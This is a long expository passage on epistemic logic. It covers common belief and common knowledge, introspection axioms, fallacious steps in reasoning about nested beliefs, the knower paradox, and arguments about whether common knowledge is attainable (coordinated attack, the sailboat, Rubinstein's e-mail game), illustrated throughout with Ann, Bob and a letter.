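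Because knowledge entails belief, common knowledge implies common belief. Common knowledge satisfies S5 if everyone's knowledge does, but common belief can lack negative introspection even if everyone's beliefs satisfy KD45. In that case, the agents may lack common belief in φ without commonly believing that they lack it.

Bonanno and Nehring give a two-world countermodel, which we can adapt to the letter. Ann and Bob both take it for granted that the letter is about the lecture. Ann then reads it without Bob noticing and finds the invitation. She has an invitation at the actual world w and a lecture to give at v.

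- Ann's belief relation links each world only to itself.
- Bob's belief relation links both w and v to v.

Both relations satisfy the KD45 conditions. At v, it is common belief that the letter is about the lecture, because no other world is reachable from v. At w, this is not common belief, because Ann believes that she has an invitation. But at w Bob believes that he is at v, so he believes that it is common belief. It is therefore not common belief at w that they lack this common belief.

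Bob's introspection is perfect in this model, but he is wrong about what Ann believes. Bonanno and Nehring (1999) prove that negative introspection for common belief rules out this kind of error. If each person's beliefs are consistent and satisfy negative introspection, then negative introspection for common belief is equivalent to the principle that if anyone believes that φ is common belief, then φ is common belief.

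The same model shows that a group may fail to know what it commonly believes. Suppose that Bob's knowledge doesn't rule out either world. At v, the two of them commonly believe that the letter is about the lecture, but Bob doesn't know that they do, because for all he knows he is at w. This can't happen with one person's own beliefs, because awareness of belief implies that a person who believes something knows that they believe it.

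The stronger conditions we might add to make common belief better behaved can bring back the collapse, even without strong belief. In their 2000 paper, Bonanno and Nehring consider three:

- It is common knowledge that nobody believes something to be common belief without knowing that it is.
- It is common knowledge that whatever is common belief is true.
- The members of the group don't disagree in a way that would let them make unboundedly profitable bets with one another.

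Together these assumptions make it common knowledge that everyone believes exactly what they know. Bonanno and Nehring rightly consider the second the least plausible, since a group can easily share a false belief.

### When introspection matters

We rarely care whether Ann believes that she believes p, but we often care what she believes about Bob's beliefs about her. In *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019) determine how much the introspection axioms matter for nested beliefs expressed by what they call agent-alternating formulas. In these formulas, an operator for one agent never occurs inside another operator for the same agent without a different agent's operator in between. For example, B_a B_b B_a p is agent-alternating, but B_a B_a p and B_a(B_b p ∧ B_a q) are not.

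For belief, adding both introspection axioms to distribution and necessitation, with or without consistency, lets us prove no new agent-alternating formulas. In the proof, Ding and colleagues unravel a model into sequences of steps in which no agent takes two steps in a row. Agent-alternating formulas depend only on such sequences, so we can choose where an agent's second consecutive step leads to make both introspection axioms hold.

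For knowledge, introspection does matter. One formula that positive introspection adds is equivalent to

K_a p → K_a ¬K_b ¬K_a p.

Let p be what the letter says. If Ann knows p, she also knows that Bob doesn't know that she is ignorant of p. By introspection, she knows that she knows p, and by the truth axiom, she knows that Bob can't know something false. The truth axiom lets us remove K_b from between Ann's two knowledge operators so that introspection applies. The same inference fails for belief. If Ann has read the letter in secret, she may well think that Bob believes she doesn't know what it says.

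Even for knowledge, introspection is not needed to prove a formula in which no agent's operator occurs anywhere inside another operator of the same agent. The implication from K_a ¬s and K_a(¬s → ¬K_b p) to K_a ¬K_b p has this form, so people who disagree about introspection can agree on this step.

Once we add an operator for common belief, the result for belief no longer holds in general, because a common belief that p includes B_a B_a p. With negative introspection we can prove, for example, that if Ann has no opinion on whether p, then it isn't common belief that if p is true, p is common belief. Among the worlds she considers possible, there is one where p is true. By negative introspection she has no opinion on p there either, so p is not common belief at that world. Without introspection, she could have an opinion on p at every world she considers possible. Ding and colleagues also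 mention Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same probabilities can't "agree to disagree", which depends on positive introspection.

### Choosing axioms for the letter

The derivation of B_a ¬K_b p from the two public premises uses neither strong belief nor introspection, and it needs entailment only for the sentence ¬K_b p, so someone who wants only this conclusion can leave out the disputed principles. DCEC comes close to this, since the rules we used from it include neither negative introspection for knowledge nor strong belief and so don't produce this collapse.

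If we also want to prove that something doesn't follow, Kraus and Lehmann's system seems the best choice, because it has both operators and a completeness theorem. Its main drawback is that people in it can't mistake their own beliefs for knowledge. Stalnaker's system is better for a story that depends on such a mistake, like the one about the prankster.

We could also avoid linking principles by using belief throughout, as we did with belief contexts, but the second premise would then be less plausible. We also shouldn't assume in that case that Ann and Bob can always tell what is common belief between them.

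We should test any axioms we choose on the hidden camera example before using them. If they have no model in which Bob knows what the letter says but Ann believes he doesn't, they are too strong.

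## Steps that look valid and are not

Even with good axioms, a derivation can fail because it includes a step the axioms don't allow. Several such steps sound natural in English.

### Moving "not" and "or"

It is tempting to go from "Ann does not believe that Bob knows" to "Ann believes that Bob does not know", or from ¬B_a K_b p to B_a ¬K_b p. English encourages this, because "I don't think he knows" usually means "I think he doesn't". The step fails in the earlier case where Ann wonders whether Bob saw the page over her shoulder, and three worlds are enough to show it:

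- At w1, p is true and Bob has seen the page.
- At w2, p is true and Bob has not seen it.
- At w3, p is false and Bob has not seen the page.

Bob can't tell w2 from w3, but he knows when he is at w1. Ann has read the letter, so at w1 and w2 she considers exactly those two worlds possible. Bob knows p at w1 but not at w2, so Ann believes neither that he knows p nor that he doesn't.

Similarly, van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that after Ann e-mails Bob the date of the dinner, she doesn't know that he knows it, but she also doesn't know that he is ignorant of it.

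The step is valid if we add the assumption that Ann has a belief about whether b knows p, B_a K_b p ∨ B_a ¬K_b p. A default can also justify such a step, as in the only-knowing derivation for Ann's secret.

Knowing that an "or" statement is true also doesn't imply knowing which part is true. Bob knows that Ann knows whether she has an invitation, K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p). It doesn't follow that he knows that she knows p, or that he knows that she knows ¬p. In the original two-world model, Bob considers both worlds possible, but K_a p is false at v and K_a ¬p is false at w.

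An agent can know that there is a thing with some property without knowing which thing it is. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a game in which Alice and Betty each draw three of seven cards and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards by speaking aloud, without Eve learning them too. Alice knows that naming Eve's card would achieve this, but there is no particular card that she knows would work, because she doesn't know which one Eve has.

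### Putting "believes" in front of a premise

We cannot assume p and then derive B_b p by necessitation. The two-world model is a counterexample, since p is true at w but Bob doesn't believe it there. Wen (2020), in *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic*, explains that modus ponens preserves truth at each world, while necessitation preserves only truth throughout a model. If φ is true at every world, then so is B_b φ, but φ can be true at one world without Bob believing it there.

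#### Local and global premises

Melvin Fitting distinguishes local premises, which we assume only about the world we are describing, from global premises, which we assume about every world in the model. Necessitation applies to global premises but not to local ones.

If we treat the two public premises of the letter example as global, the derivation becomes very short:

1. ¬s (global premise)
2. ¬s → ¬K_b p (global premise)
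3. ¬K_b p (lines 1 and 2)
4. B_a ¬K_b p (necessitation, line 3)

But we have also assumed that p is true. If we added p as a third global premise, necessitation would give K_b p, which contradicts line 3. So p has to be a local premise.

The derivation assumes common knowledge by making φ a global premise. Fitting proved that a conclusion follows from a global premise φ exactly if it follows from the local premises φ, □φ, □□φ and so on, where □ is the operator for necessity or knowledge. With two agents, the list contains φ preceded by every string of K_a's and K_b's, so assuming the whole list amounts to assuming that φ is true and common knowledge. A particular derivation needs only part of the list. Chagrov and Zakharyaschev showed that if we apply necessitation m times to lines that depend on φ, the premises with up to m boxes are enough. This fits the muddy children puzzle, where a limited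 depth of nested knowledge was enough for a given number of children.

#### Does the deduction theorem fail?

By the deduction theorem, if ψ follows from φ, then φ → ψ is a theorem. Fagin and colleagues reject this for modal logic in their textbook because of necessitation. Other textbooks accept it, and one leaves the proof as an easy exercise.

Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, trace the disagreement to what "follows from" means. The axiom systems were designed for proving theorems, so every line of a proof was a theorem and necessitation was always safe. If we add an assumption to the axioms, necessitation applies to it too, and the deduction theorem fails. Hakli and Negri instead allow necessitation only on lines that depend on no assumptions. First-order logic has the same kind of restriction, which is why we can't assume that x is odd and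 conclude that every number is odd.

With this restriction, they can prove the deduction theorem by working through a derivation step by step. The case that was supposed to cause trouble is a last step that introduces K_a χ by necessitation. In that case χ depends on no assumptions, so K_a χ is a theorem, and so is φ → K_a χ for any φ. They also prove that K_b p can't be derived from p. In their cut-free sequent calculus, only one rule could end such a derivation, and it would require p to be a theorem.

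Another argument that the deduction theorem fails is based on models, with the theorem taken to mean that φ → ψ is valid whenever the validity of φ would guarantee the validity of ψ. Hakli and Negri reply that the theorem in this sense is false even without modal operators. Let p and q be two unrelated simple sentences. Since p isn't valid, "if p is valid, then q is valid" is trivially true, but p → q isn't valid.

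Wen finds six definitions of "follows from" in the literature and proves that three of them are equivalent. The first is the restriction on necessitation. The second says that ψ follows from some premises if it is a theorem that their conjunction implies ψ. This makes the deduction theorem true by definition, but Wen objects that it also makes the theorem useless, because we can no longer prove φ → ψ by assuming φ and arguing to ψ. The third drops necessitation and adds, as further axioms, every axiom with any number of boxes in front.

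The dispute is therefore about definitions, and neither side thinks Bob knows every truth. But Hakli and Negri's definition is the best for nested beliefs, because most of our premises are facts about a particular room, and we want to reason from them without assuming that everyone in the room believes them.

#### The condition in R_B

DCEC's rule R_B requires Bob to believe the sentences in Γ; it isn't enough that they are true. Let e mean that Ann will be out this evening. Both p and p → e are true and together imply e. Bob may well believe p → e, since he knows what an invitation is. But he doesn't believe p, so we can't use R_B to conclude that he believes e.

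A less obvious way to make the same mistake is to use other premises of our own proof when we check what is provable from Γ. If this were allowed, we could let Γ be empty, "prove" p from our assumption that p is true, and conclude that Bob believes p.

### Losing track of the time or the group

If we leave out times, "Bob did not know p at noon" and "Bob does not know p now" both become ¬K_b p. Suppose that Ann leaves the letter on the table in the afternoon and sees Bob read it. In the evening, the first of these formulas is true and the second is false:

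- B(a, evening, ¬K(b, noon, p))
- B(a, evening, ¬K(b, evening, p))

If Ann believes that Bob didn't know p at noon, it doesn't follow that she believes he doesn't know p now. That step needs the further premise that Ann believes Bob hasn't learnt p since noon. She might infer this from the event calculus's principle of inertia, but only if she believes that nothing has happened since noon to inform him.

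Ann doesn't know that Bob knows about the dinner until she reads his reply. If the statements about what she knows don't include times, her earlier ignorance contradicts her later knowledge. Forming a belief can even make it false. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis, 1988) gives the example of an agent with exactly two beliefs who notices this and comes to believe it, which gives the agent a third belief.

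Common knowledge also needs a label for the group that has it. Let C_ab φ mean that φ is common knowledge between Ann and Bob, let s mean that Bob has seen the letter, and let Charlie be Bob's roommate, who is at home while Ann reads. C_ab ¬s doesn't imply that Charlie knows ¬s. A counterexample is a model with two worlds, one where Bob has seen the letter and one where he hasn't, which Ann and Bob can tell apart but Charlie can't.

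Anything that is common knowledge in a group is also common knowledge in any smaller group within it, because every chain of "Ann knows that Bob knows that …" for the smaller group is also a chain for the larger one. But we can't infer that something is common knowledge in a larger group because it is common knowledge in each of the smaller groups that make it up. Suppose Ann tells Bob about her invitation face to face, and Bob later discusses it with Charlie in private. The invitation is then common knowledge between Ann and Bob, and also between Bob and Charlie. It isn't common knowledge among the three of them, because Ann doesn't know that Charlie knows about it.

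### The killer and the owner of the knife

The next error is to replace a term inside a belief with another term for the same person. Suppose Ann's letter is from a friend who gives away the ending of a detective story that she and Bob are both reading. The killer is the owner of the knife. Let k stand for the killer and o for the owner of the knife, so that k = o is true. Bob believes that the owner of the knife is the owner of the knife, B_b(o = o), as anyone would. If we replace the first o with k, we get B_b(k = o), that Bob believes the killer is the owner of the knife. This doesn't follow, because Bob hasn't read the letter and may not believe that k = o.

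The killer, k, and the owner of the knife, o, are the same person in the actual world but different people in some of the worlds Bob considers possible. We may substitute one name for the other inside Bob's beliefs only if he believes that they name the same person. If he believes that k = o and that the owner of the knife is left-handed, then he believes that the killer is left-handed.

A modal logic can simply forbid the bad substitution. If we treat "believes" as an ordinary first-order predicate, we can't, because first-order logic always lets us replace equals by equals. Let same(x, y) be a term for the proposition that x and y are the same person. Then:

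1. k = o (premise)
2. Believes(b, same(o, o)) (premise)
3. ¬Believes(b, same(k, o)) (premise)
4. same(k, o) = same(o, o) (line 1)
5. Believes(b, same(k, o)) (lines 2 and 4)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, even though all three premises are true in the story. Nested beliefs make this worse. Ann knows all three premises, so this logic would make her beliefs inconsistent just because she is right about Bob's ignorance.

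Perlis gives a similar example, in which Bill and Kathy have the same phone number. John knows Bill's number, and substitution then implies that he believes Bill's number is the same as Kathy's, which he may never have considered. Perlis points out that we can avoid this within first-order logic by letting people believe quoted sentences. In Believes(b, 'k = o'), the k is a letter inside a name for a sentence. 'k = o' and 'o = o' are different sentences even if k and o are the same person, so line 4 no longer follows.

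### Belief as a predicate of sentences

Quotation also lets us say things that ordinary modal logic can't express, such as "Bob believes something false about the letter". Unfortunately, it allows sentences that refer to themselves.

#### The knower paradox

Suppose Ann's letter contains only the sentence "Bob does not know that this sentence is true". Call this sentence κ, and let K_b('κ') mean that Bob knows κ.

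1. κ ↔ ¬K_b('κ') (what κ says)
2. K_b('κ') → κ (truth axiom)
3. ¬K_b('κ') (lines 1 and 2)
4. κ (lines 1 and 3)
5. K_b('κ') (necessitation, line 4)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Bob can't know a Moore sentence such as p ∧ ¬K_b p either, but we can't prove a Moore sentence from the axioms, whereas here we seem to have proved κ.

In the letter example, line 5 misuses necessitation, because line 1 is a premise about a piece of paper, not a theorem. But in a language that can express basic arithmetic, Gödel's fixed-point lemma gives a sentence for which line 1 is a theorem, so every step is valid. Perlis gets the same result by adding a function that describes substitutions in sentences. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox in 1960, and Montague proved a related result for necessity in 1963. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes both as generalisations of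 Tarski's theorem about truth.

The introduction rule that causes the problem is necessitation. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) uses a version without it and instead assumes that Bob knows the truth axiom for his own knowledge, K_b('K_b('κ') → κ'). Line 4 depends only on lines 1 and 2, so if Bob knows both lines and knows what follows from what he knows, he knows κ.

#### Thomason's version for belief

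Since beliefs can be false, we might hope to avoid the paradox by dropping the truth axiom. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that this isn't enough. Perlis lists the conditions on an agent who also believes a suitable theory of arithmetic:

- T1: If Bob believes φ, he believes that he believes it.
- T2: Bob believes that if he believes φ, then φ is true.
- T3: Bob believes every logically valid sentence.
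- T4: If Bob believes an implication and its "if" part, he believes its "then" part.

Let β be a sentence equivalent to ¬B_b('β'). We can argue as follows:

1. Bob believes β ↔ ¬B_b('β'). (arithmetic)
2. Bob believes B_b('β') → β. (T2)
3. Bob believes ¬B_b('β'). (lines 1 and 2, T3, T4)
4. Bob believes β. (lines 1 and 3, T3, T4)
5. Bob believes B_b('β'). (line 4, T1)
6. Bob believes everything. (lines 3 and 5, T3, T4)

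The introduction rule at the crucial line 5 is positive introspection, which turns Bob's belief in β into a belief about that belief. We have shown only that Bob has contradictory beliefs, without deriving a contradiction ourselves. This is still a problem for nested beliefs, because if Ann believes that Bob meets these conditions, she has to conclude that he believes p, even if he has never looked at her letter.

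T2 looks like the weakest condition. Thomason's result shows, as *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) remarks, that even believing in one's own soundness is fatal here, whether or not one is sound. A modest person who rejects T2 must also reject T3, T4 or negative introspection, because together they imply it. If Bob believes φ, he also believes that φ is true if he believes it. If he doesn't believe φ, he believes that he doesn't, and so again believes the implication.

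#### Remedies

The most common remedy is to treat belief as an operator again. All four of Thomason's conditions hold for the operator B_b in KD45, but they cause no problem there because no formula β is equivalent to ¬B_b β. In a model with a single world, which is accessible to Bob, B_b φ is true exactly if φ is. If β were equivalent to ¬B_b β, it would therefore be equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible. The same model rules out κ for knowledge.

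But operators help only because the usual modal languages can't be used to refer to their own sentences. Perlis argues that modal logics are no safer than first-order ones once they have the same means of self-reference. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, also denies that switching to operators is enough to escape the paradox. Perlis thinks a program with common sense needs self-reference, for example to represent that one of its own beliefs is false.

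A second remedy is to divide the language into levels, as Tarski did for truth. The lowest knowledge predicate applies only to sentences that don't mention knowledge, the next only to sentences about knowledge at the lowest level, and so on. No predicate applies to a sentence that contains it, so we can't construct κ. This is awkward for common knowledge, because C p implies knowledge nested to every depth. In the fixed-point axiom, C p ↔ E(p ∧ C p), the E would also have to belong to a higher level than the C p inside it. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow 2023) avoids levels by using a single knowledge predicate together with a truth predicate. The truth axiom becomes "whatever is known is true". To get from "κ is true" to κ itself, we would need principles about truth, and Tarski's theorem already limits which of those we can have.

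The third remedy is to weaken the rules. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* keeps the truth axiom but gives up necessitation and restricts what the knower knows about the truth axiom. Bob's knowledge is then always true, but he doesn't fully know that it is. This rules out possible-worlds models, because necessitation always holds in them. Perlis suggests instead that the paradoxes arise because the theories compress into one moment what a real reasoner would do in several. Bob could first conclude that he doesn't believe β, then come to believe β, and then drop the first belief because it is out of date.

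For the letter, operators are the best choice because none of our derivations needs a sentence that refers to itself. Predicates are more useful for general statements about what people believe. In *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, Laan (2025) argues that Montague's paradox is not a good reason for philosophers to neglect predicates.

### Which errors each view prevents

The operator view prevents the knower paradox by not giving names to sentences. It can also keep us from confusing one group's common knowledge with another's if we always write the group next to C. Countermodels are a good way to expose a misplaced "not", but only if someone looks for one. The view does least to prevent mistakes about premises, because "from φ infer K_a φ" looks like a rule that we can apply to any line of a proof, although it applies only to theorems.

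DCEC does better here, since R_B explicitly requires Bob to believe the sentences in Γ. It also puts a time in every mental operator, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord designed ShadowProver to prevent substitution inside those operators. But its common knowledge operator, C, takes a time but no group of agents. If we add Charlie to a DCEC description of the letter, rule R3 lets us derive that he knows Bob hasn't seen it.

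Lewis's account prevents that mistake by requiring each group member to have reason to believe that the scene in the room holds, and Charlie has no such reason. It also blocks the step from a truth to a belief, which Sillari's definition of indication allowed, because a fact gives people no reason to believe anything else unless they have reason to believe the fact. Finally, lacking a reason to believe that Bob knows p is not the same as having a reason to believe that he doesn't. But Lewis's conditions don't mention times, so we have to include the times in the description of the scene.

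Under only-knowing, we can't accidentally add a belief to Bob's. If β is all he knows and β doesn't imply p, then B_b p contradicts O_b β. Ann can move a "not" inward only by using a default, which we have to write down. However, O_b β describes Bob at a single moment and has no time index. If Bob reads the letter after noon and we keep using the noon description in the evening, we can still prove that he doesn't know the letter's contents.

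## Whether common knowledge can be had

Most of our derivations for the letter start from something that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. An old objection is that nobody can have common knowledge, because it requires knowing infinitely many things. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, also rejects common knowledge, but for a different reason. Knowing infinitely many things can be easy. Anyone who knows that there are no unicorns also knows that there are not exactly seven, not exactly eight, and so on for every larger number. The more serious arguments rely on situations in which some level of the series is false, because each person has limited information about what the other has seen or heard.

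### Coordinated attack

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general attacks without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn". Let m be the proposition that A has proposed attacking at dawn, and suppose that tonight the messenger always gets through.

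1. The message reaches B. Now K_B m is true, but A doesn't know that the message has arrived.
2. B's acknowledgement reaches A. Now K_A K_B m is true, but B doesn't know that the acknowledgement has arrived.
3. A's reply to the acknowledgement reaches B. Now K_B K_A K_B m is true, but A doesn't know this.

Halpern and Moses (1990) point out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. Here, after n delivered messages, Eⁿm is true but Eⁿ⁺¹m is false, because the last sender doesn't know whether the last message arrived.

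No cleverer plan would get the generals to attack. Without any messages they don't attack. Suppose k delivered messages are never enough, but under some plan the generals attack after k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't. Since under the plan neither general ever attacks alone, the other would attack too. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts our assumption.

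Halpern and Moses explain this result in terms of common knowledge. Under a correct plan, an attacking general knows that both are attacking, so by the induction rule for C the attack is common knowledge. But they also prove that if messages can always fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge that wouldn't have without messages. (If everyone can see the same clock, it can still become common knowledge that it is five o'clock.) The generals therefore never attack.

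Ann and Bob can see each other and don't need a messenger, but Halpern and Moses also show that common knowledge must arise for everyone at the same moment. If φ is common knowledge, Ann knows that it is. So if her information hasn't changed in the last second, φ was already common knowledge a second ago, and the same goes for Bob. For ¬s ("Bob has not seen the letter") to become common knowledge when they first notice each other, both must take in the scene at exactly the same instant. *Common knowledge revisited* points out that each must also learn infinitely many new facts at that instant. Strictly speaking, neither people nor ordinary computer networks can guarantee this.

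Halpern and Moses nevertheless think it can be safe to act as if something were common knowledge, provided nobody will ever receive information that contradicts this. Suppose Bob notices the scene a tenth of a second after Ann, and neither ever finds out. Their experiences would have been the same if they had noticed each other simultaneously, so the assumption does them no harm. The hidden camera case is different because what Bob sees on his screen contradicts the assumption that ¬s is common knowledge.

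### The sailboat

In Lederman's main example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show that involves neither messages nor timing. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast and then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone, or presses when the mast isn't taller, pays $100. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall, and both players can clearly see it and each other's faces. It seems completely public that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

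However, people make small errors when they judge heights by eye. Lederman supposes that if two masts differ by 3%, the players can tell which is taller only 80% of the time. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 3% shorter, or 291 cm, to Columba. ("For all he knows, φ" means that he doesn't know ¬φ.) If it did look 291 cm tall to her, then for all she knew it would look about 282 cm tall to him. The hosts have explained these facts about eyesight to both players in public. If whatever is public among ideal reasoners is common knowledge, we can repeat the step as often as we like. After k steps of "for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, …", the mast looks 300 × 0.97ᵏ cm tall:

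| Steps | Apparent height |
|---|---|
| 1 | 291.0 cm |
| 2 | 282.3 cm |
| 3 | 273.8 cm |
| 10 | 221.2 cm |
| 20 | 163.1 cm |
| 36 | 100.2 cm |
| 37 | 97.2 cm |

At step 37 the mast looks 97.2 cm tall, and if it looks that tall to someone, then for all that person knows, it is that tall. This adds one more step, so E³⁸ of "the mast is taller than 100 cm" is false, and the players don't have common knowledge of it. A smaller margin only makes the chain longer. With steps of 1 cm, the apparent height falls below 100 cm at step 201.

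The argument doesn't require the players to be unsure of what they themselves know. Lederman constructs a model in which all the premises hold and everyone who knows something knows that they know it. The players in this model lack precise knowledge of how the mast looks to each other.

A similar argument applies to the letter. Suppose Ann holds the page at 120 degrees to Bob, where 0 degrees means it faces him directly, and that he could read it at less than 60 degrees. If the same 3% margin applies to angles and is public, the apparent angle falls below 60 degrees after 23 steps. So ¬s is not common knowledge, even though neither of them doubts it.

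Lederman extends the argument to everything else the players might commonly know. By varying Roman's apparent colour, size and shape a little at each step, we reach a level k at which, for all the players know, Roman is a rock. Rocks know nothing, so the players know nothing at level k + 1. This conclusion contradicts the operator view, on which necessitation makes every theorem common knowledge, including "p or not p". Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to limit how many times we may apply necessitation. Lederman's formal version of the sailboat argument doesn't use necessitation.

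The argument applies less directly to ordinary people. Its premises require the players to know the margin, to know that they both know it, and so on for dozens of levels. The game show's hosts make the margin public, but nobody has done this for Ann and Bob. Lederman concedes that people seldom, if ever, have such public information, so the argument doesn't prove that they never have common knowledge. The argument does seem to refute the principle that whatever is public among ideal reasoners is common knowledge. Denying that the margin is common knowledge wouldn't save the principle, because the margin is public too.

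### Replies to the sailboat argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immerman (2021) replies that people often know of gaps in the range of possibilities. Suppose the players know that someone has stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm. The mast might look 291 cm tall to Columba, but she would know that it couldn't be. Her error and Roman's then don't accumulate, because at each step the real mast must still be at least 300 cm or at most 100 cm tall. The letter may involve a similar gap. If the writing is legible only from within a metre and Bob's chair is five metres away, he would be too far away to read it even if someone's estimate of his position were slightly off.

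Lederman accepts that other information can block the argument in particular cases, but thinks that some small variation is possible even given everything a person has seen, heard and remembered. This is plausible, but small variations don't cross a wide gap, so the reply succeeds at least where people know of such a gap.

#### Reasons that stay with the best estimate

Bozdag and Roy use Lewis's account to explain how the rough height of the mast can be public without being common knowledge. They assume that the players' shared view of the stage and of each other is a basis for both the fact that the mast is taller than 100 cm and the facts about the margin. By Lewis's theorem, Roman then has reason to believe that Columba has reason to believe, and so on without end, that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

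This series holds because considering something possible is much weaker than having reason to believe it. Suppose the margin is 10 cm. Roman can't rule out that the mast is 290 cm tall, and if it were, Columba couldn't rule out 280 cm. Each step moves to the edge of what someone can't rule out, so the errors add up. But Roman has no reason to believe that the mast is 290 cm tall, because his best estimate is 300 cm. He has reason to believe only that if it were 290 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe that it was between 280 and 300 cm.

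Likewise, the players have reason to believe that if the mast were 50 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe that it was between 40 and 60 cm. That would contradict her having reason to believe that it is taller than 100 cm. But we could infer that she has reason to believe it is between 40 and 60 cm only if the players had reason to believe that the mast is 50 cm tall, and they don't.

Bozdag and Roy use a model to show that these claims are consistent. At the actual world, each player considers 290, 300 and 310 cm possible, with 300 cm the most plausible. Unlike knowledge, reason to believe requires truth only at the most plausible of these worlds. Links between worlds lead from 300 to 290 to 280 cm and eventually below 100 cm, so there is no common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. At every level, however, reason to believe depends only on the 300 cm world, where the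 mast is taller than 100 cm.

The model makes this easy by giving both players reason to believe the exact height. Suppose instead that they have reason to believe only that the mast is within 10 cm of 300 cm. The facts about the margin would then support a range that widens by another 10 cm at each level. We could keep "taller than 100 cm" at every level only by assuming that their shared view is a basis for it. Bozdag and Roy find this assumption plausible but don't argue for it in detail.

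Lederman would probably reject it. He holds that the premises are at least as plausible with "justifiedly believes" in place of "knows", so common justified belief fails too. On his view, Roman isn't justified in believing that the mast doesn't look 291 cm tall to Columba. On Bozdag and Roy's view, Roman's best estimate gives him a reason to believe that Columba's estimate is the same. Which view is right depends on how much a best estimate supports very precise claims, and the sailboat example alone can't settle this.

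Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, rejects the infinite series as a definition of common knowledge. On her account, a group commonly knows something when its members are united in a state of mind whose contents must be true, and signals such as eye contact help to unite them. Ann and Bob might well achieve this. But to derive what Ann believes about Bob, we would still need a principle for inferring what each knows about the other from their united state of mind.

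### Premises of limited depth

If the critics are right, the first few levels of knowledge are still available. With a 3% margin, Lederman's argument leaves mutual knowledge of the mast's rough height intact at every level below 37. For Ann's belief about Bob one level is enough, because the derivations from the two public premises use only her own knowledge of them. In general:

If φ → ψ is a theorem, then Eⁿφ implies ψ preceded by any string of n knowledge operators.

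To prove this, we apply necessitation and distribution n times. For example, to derive that Bob knows that Ann knows he doesn't know p (K_b K_a ¬K_b p), we need E² of the two premises together. We saw that the case of two muddy children also needs only premises of depth two. If Ann and Bob communicate by unreliable messages, n delivered messages are enough for a conclusion with n operators in front.

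Eⁿφ is less convenient to work from than common knowledge because each step uses up one level, so we have to decide in advance how deeply nested a conclusion we want. With common knowledge we never run out of levels, since C φ implies E C φ by the fixed-point axiom.

Lederman thinks that people can also coordinate without common knowledge. Roman can press his button because he knows from experience that people do their part when they have, say, four levels of mutual knowledge that doing so is best for everyone. More realistically, he may just look at the mast, check that Columba is looking too, and expect her to do what people usually do.

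### Common p-belief

We can also lower the standard at each level instead of shortening the series. Monderer and Samet (1989) did this with common p-belief, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Here p is a probability, but we write it as x because p already stands for the content of the letter. A person x-believes φ if φ has a probability of at least x given that person's information. Common x-belief replaces knowledge with x-belief at every level of the usual endless series.

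Suppose Ann e-mails Bob the date of a dinner, e-mails arrive with probability 0.99, and Bob doesn't reply. Let D mean that the message has arrived, and suppose that it has.

1. Bob is certain of D, and Ann gives it probability 0.99, so both 0.99-believe D.
2. Line 1 is true whenever D is. Since both give D a probability of at least 0.99, they give line 1 at least the same probability.
3. Line 2 is also true whenever D is, so we can repeat the step without end.

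D is therefore common 0.99-belief after a single message. But Ann doesn't know that the message has arrived, so D isn't even shared knowledge.

#### The e-mail game

The difference between high probability and many levels of knowledge can affect what people should do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, Lizzi and Joanna want the chef Aldo to cook them dinner. He is at restaurant A with probability 0.51 and at restaurant B with probability 0.49. Each of them gets 2 if they meet where Aldo is, and 0 if they meet at the other restaurant. Going to A alone gives 0, but going to B alone gives −4. Only Lizzi knows where Aldo is, and she e-mails Joanna only if he is at B.

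Suppose again that messages arrive with probability 0.99 and that nobody replies. If Joanna goes to B whenever she gets the message, then after sending it Lizzi can expect

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−4) = 1.94

from going to B, and 0 from going to A. So it is rational for both to go to B, in line with a general result of Monderer and Samet's.

Now suppose their computers automatically confirm every message, including every confirmation, until one goes missing. If Lizzi receives no confirmation, either her message went missing (probability 0.01) or Joanna's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna has heard nothing and goes to A, where Aldo probably is. Lizzi therefore expects a loss from going to B, so she goes to A. If Joanna has received the message but no reply to her confirmation, she can reason about Lizzi in the same way, and so on.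 Rubinstein proved that both go to A after any finite number of confirmations, so the extra levels of knowledge leave them worse off.

This is a strange result, because most people would surely go to B after a few confirmations. Lederman blames the assumption that both players' rationality is common knowledge. Without that assumption, Lizzi can go to B if she thinks it likely enough that Joanna will go there even against her own interest.

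#### What degrees of belief cost

The degree of belief we can guarantee may fall when we combine premises. If Ann gives probability 0.95 to ¬s and also to ¬s → ¬K_b p, we can conclude only that she gives at least 0.90 to ¬K_b p, because the two premises might be false in different cases. With ten such premises, the guaranteed minimum would be 0.5. We can avoid this loss by treating the premises as a single conjunction. If the conjunction is common 0.95-belief, so is everything it implies.

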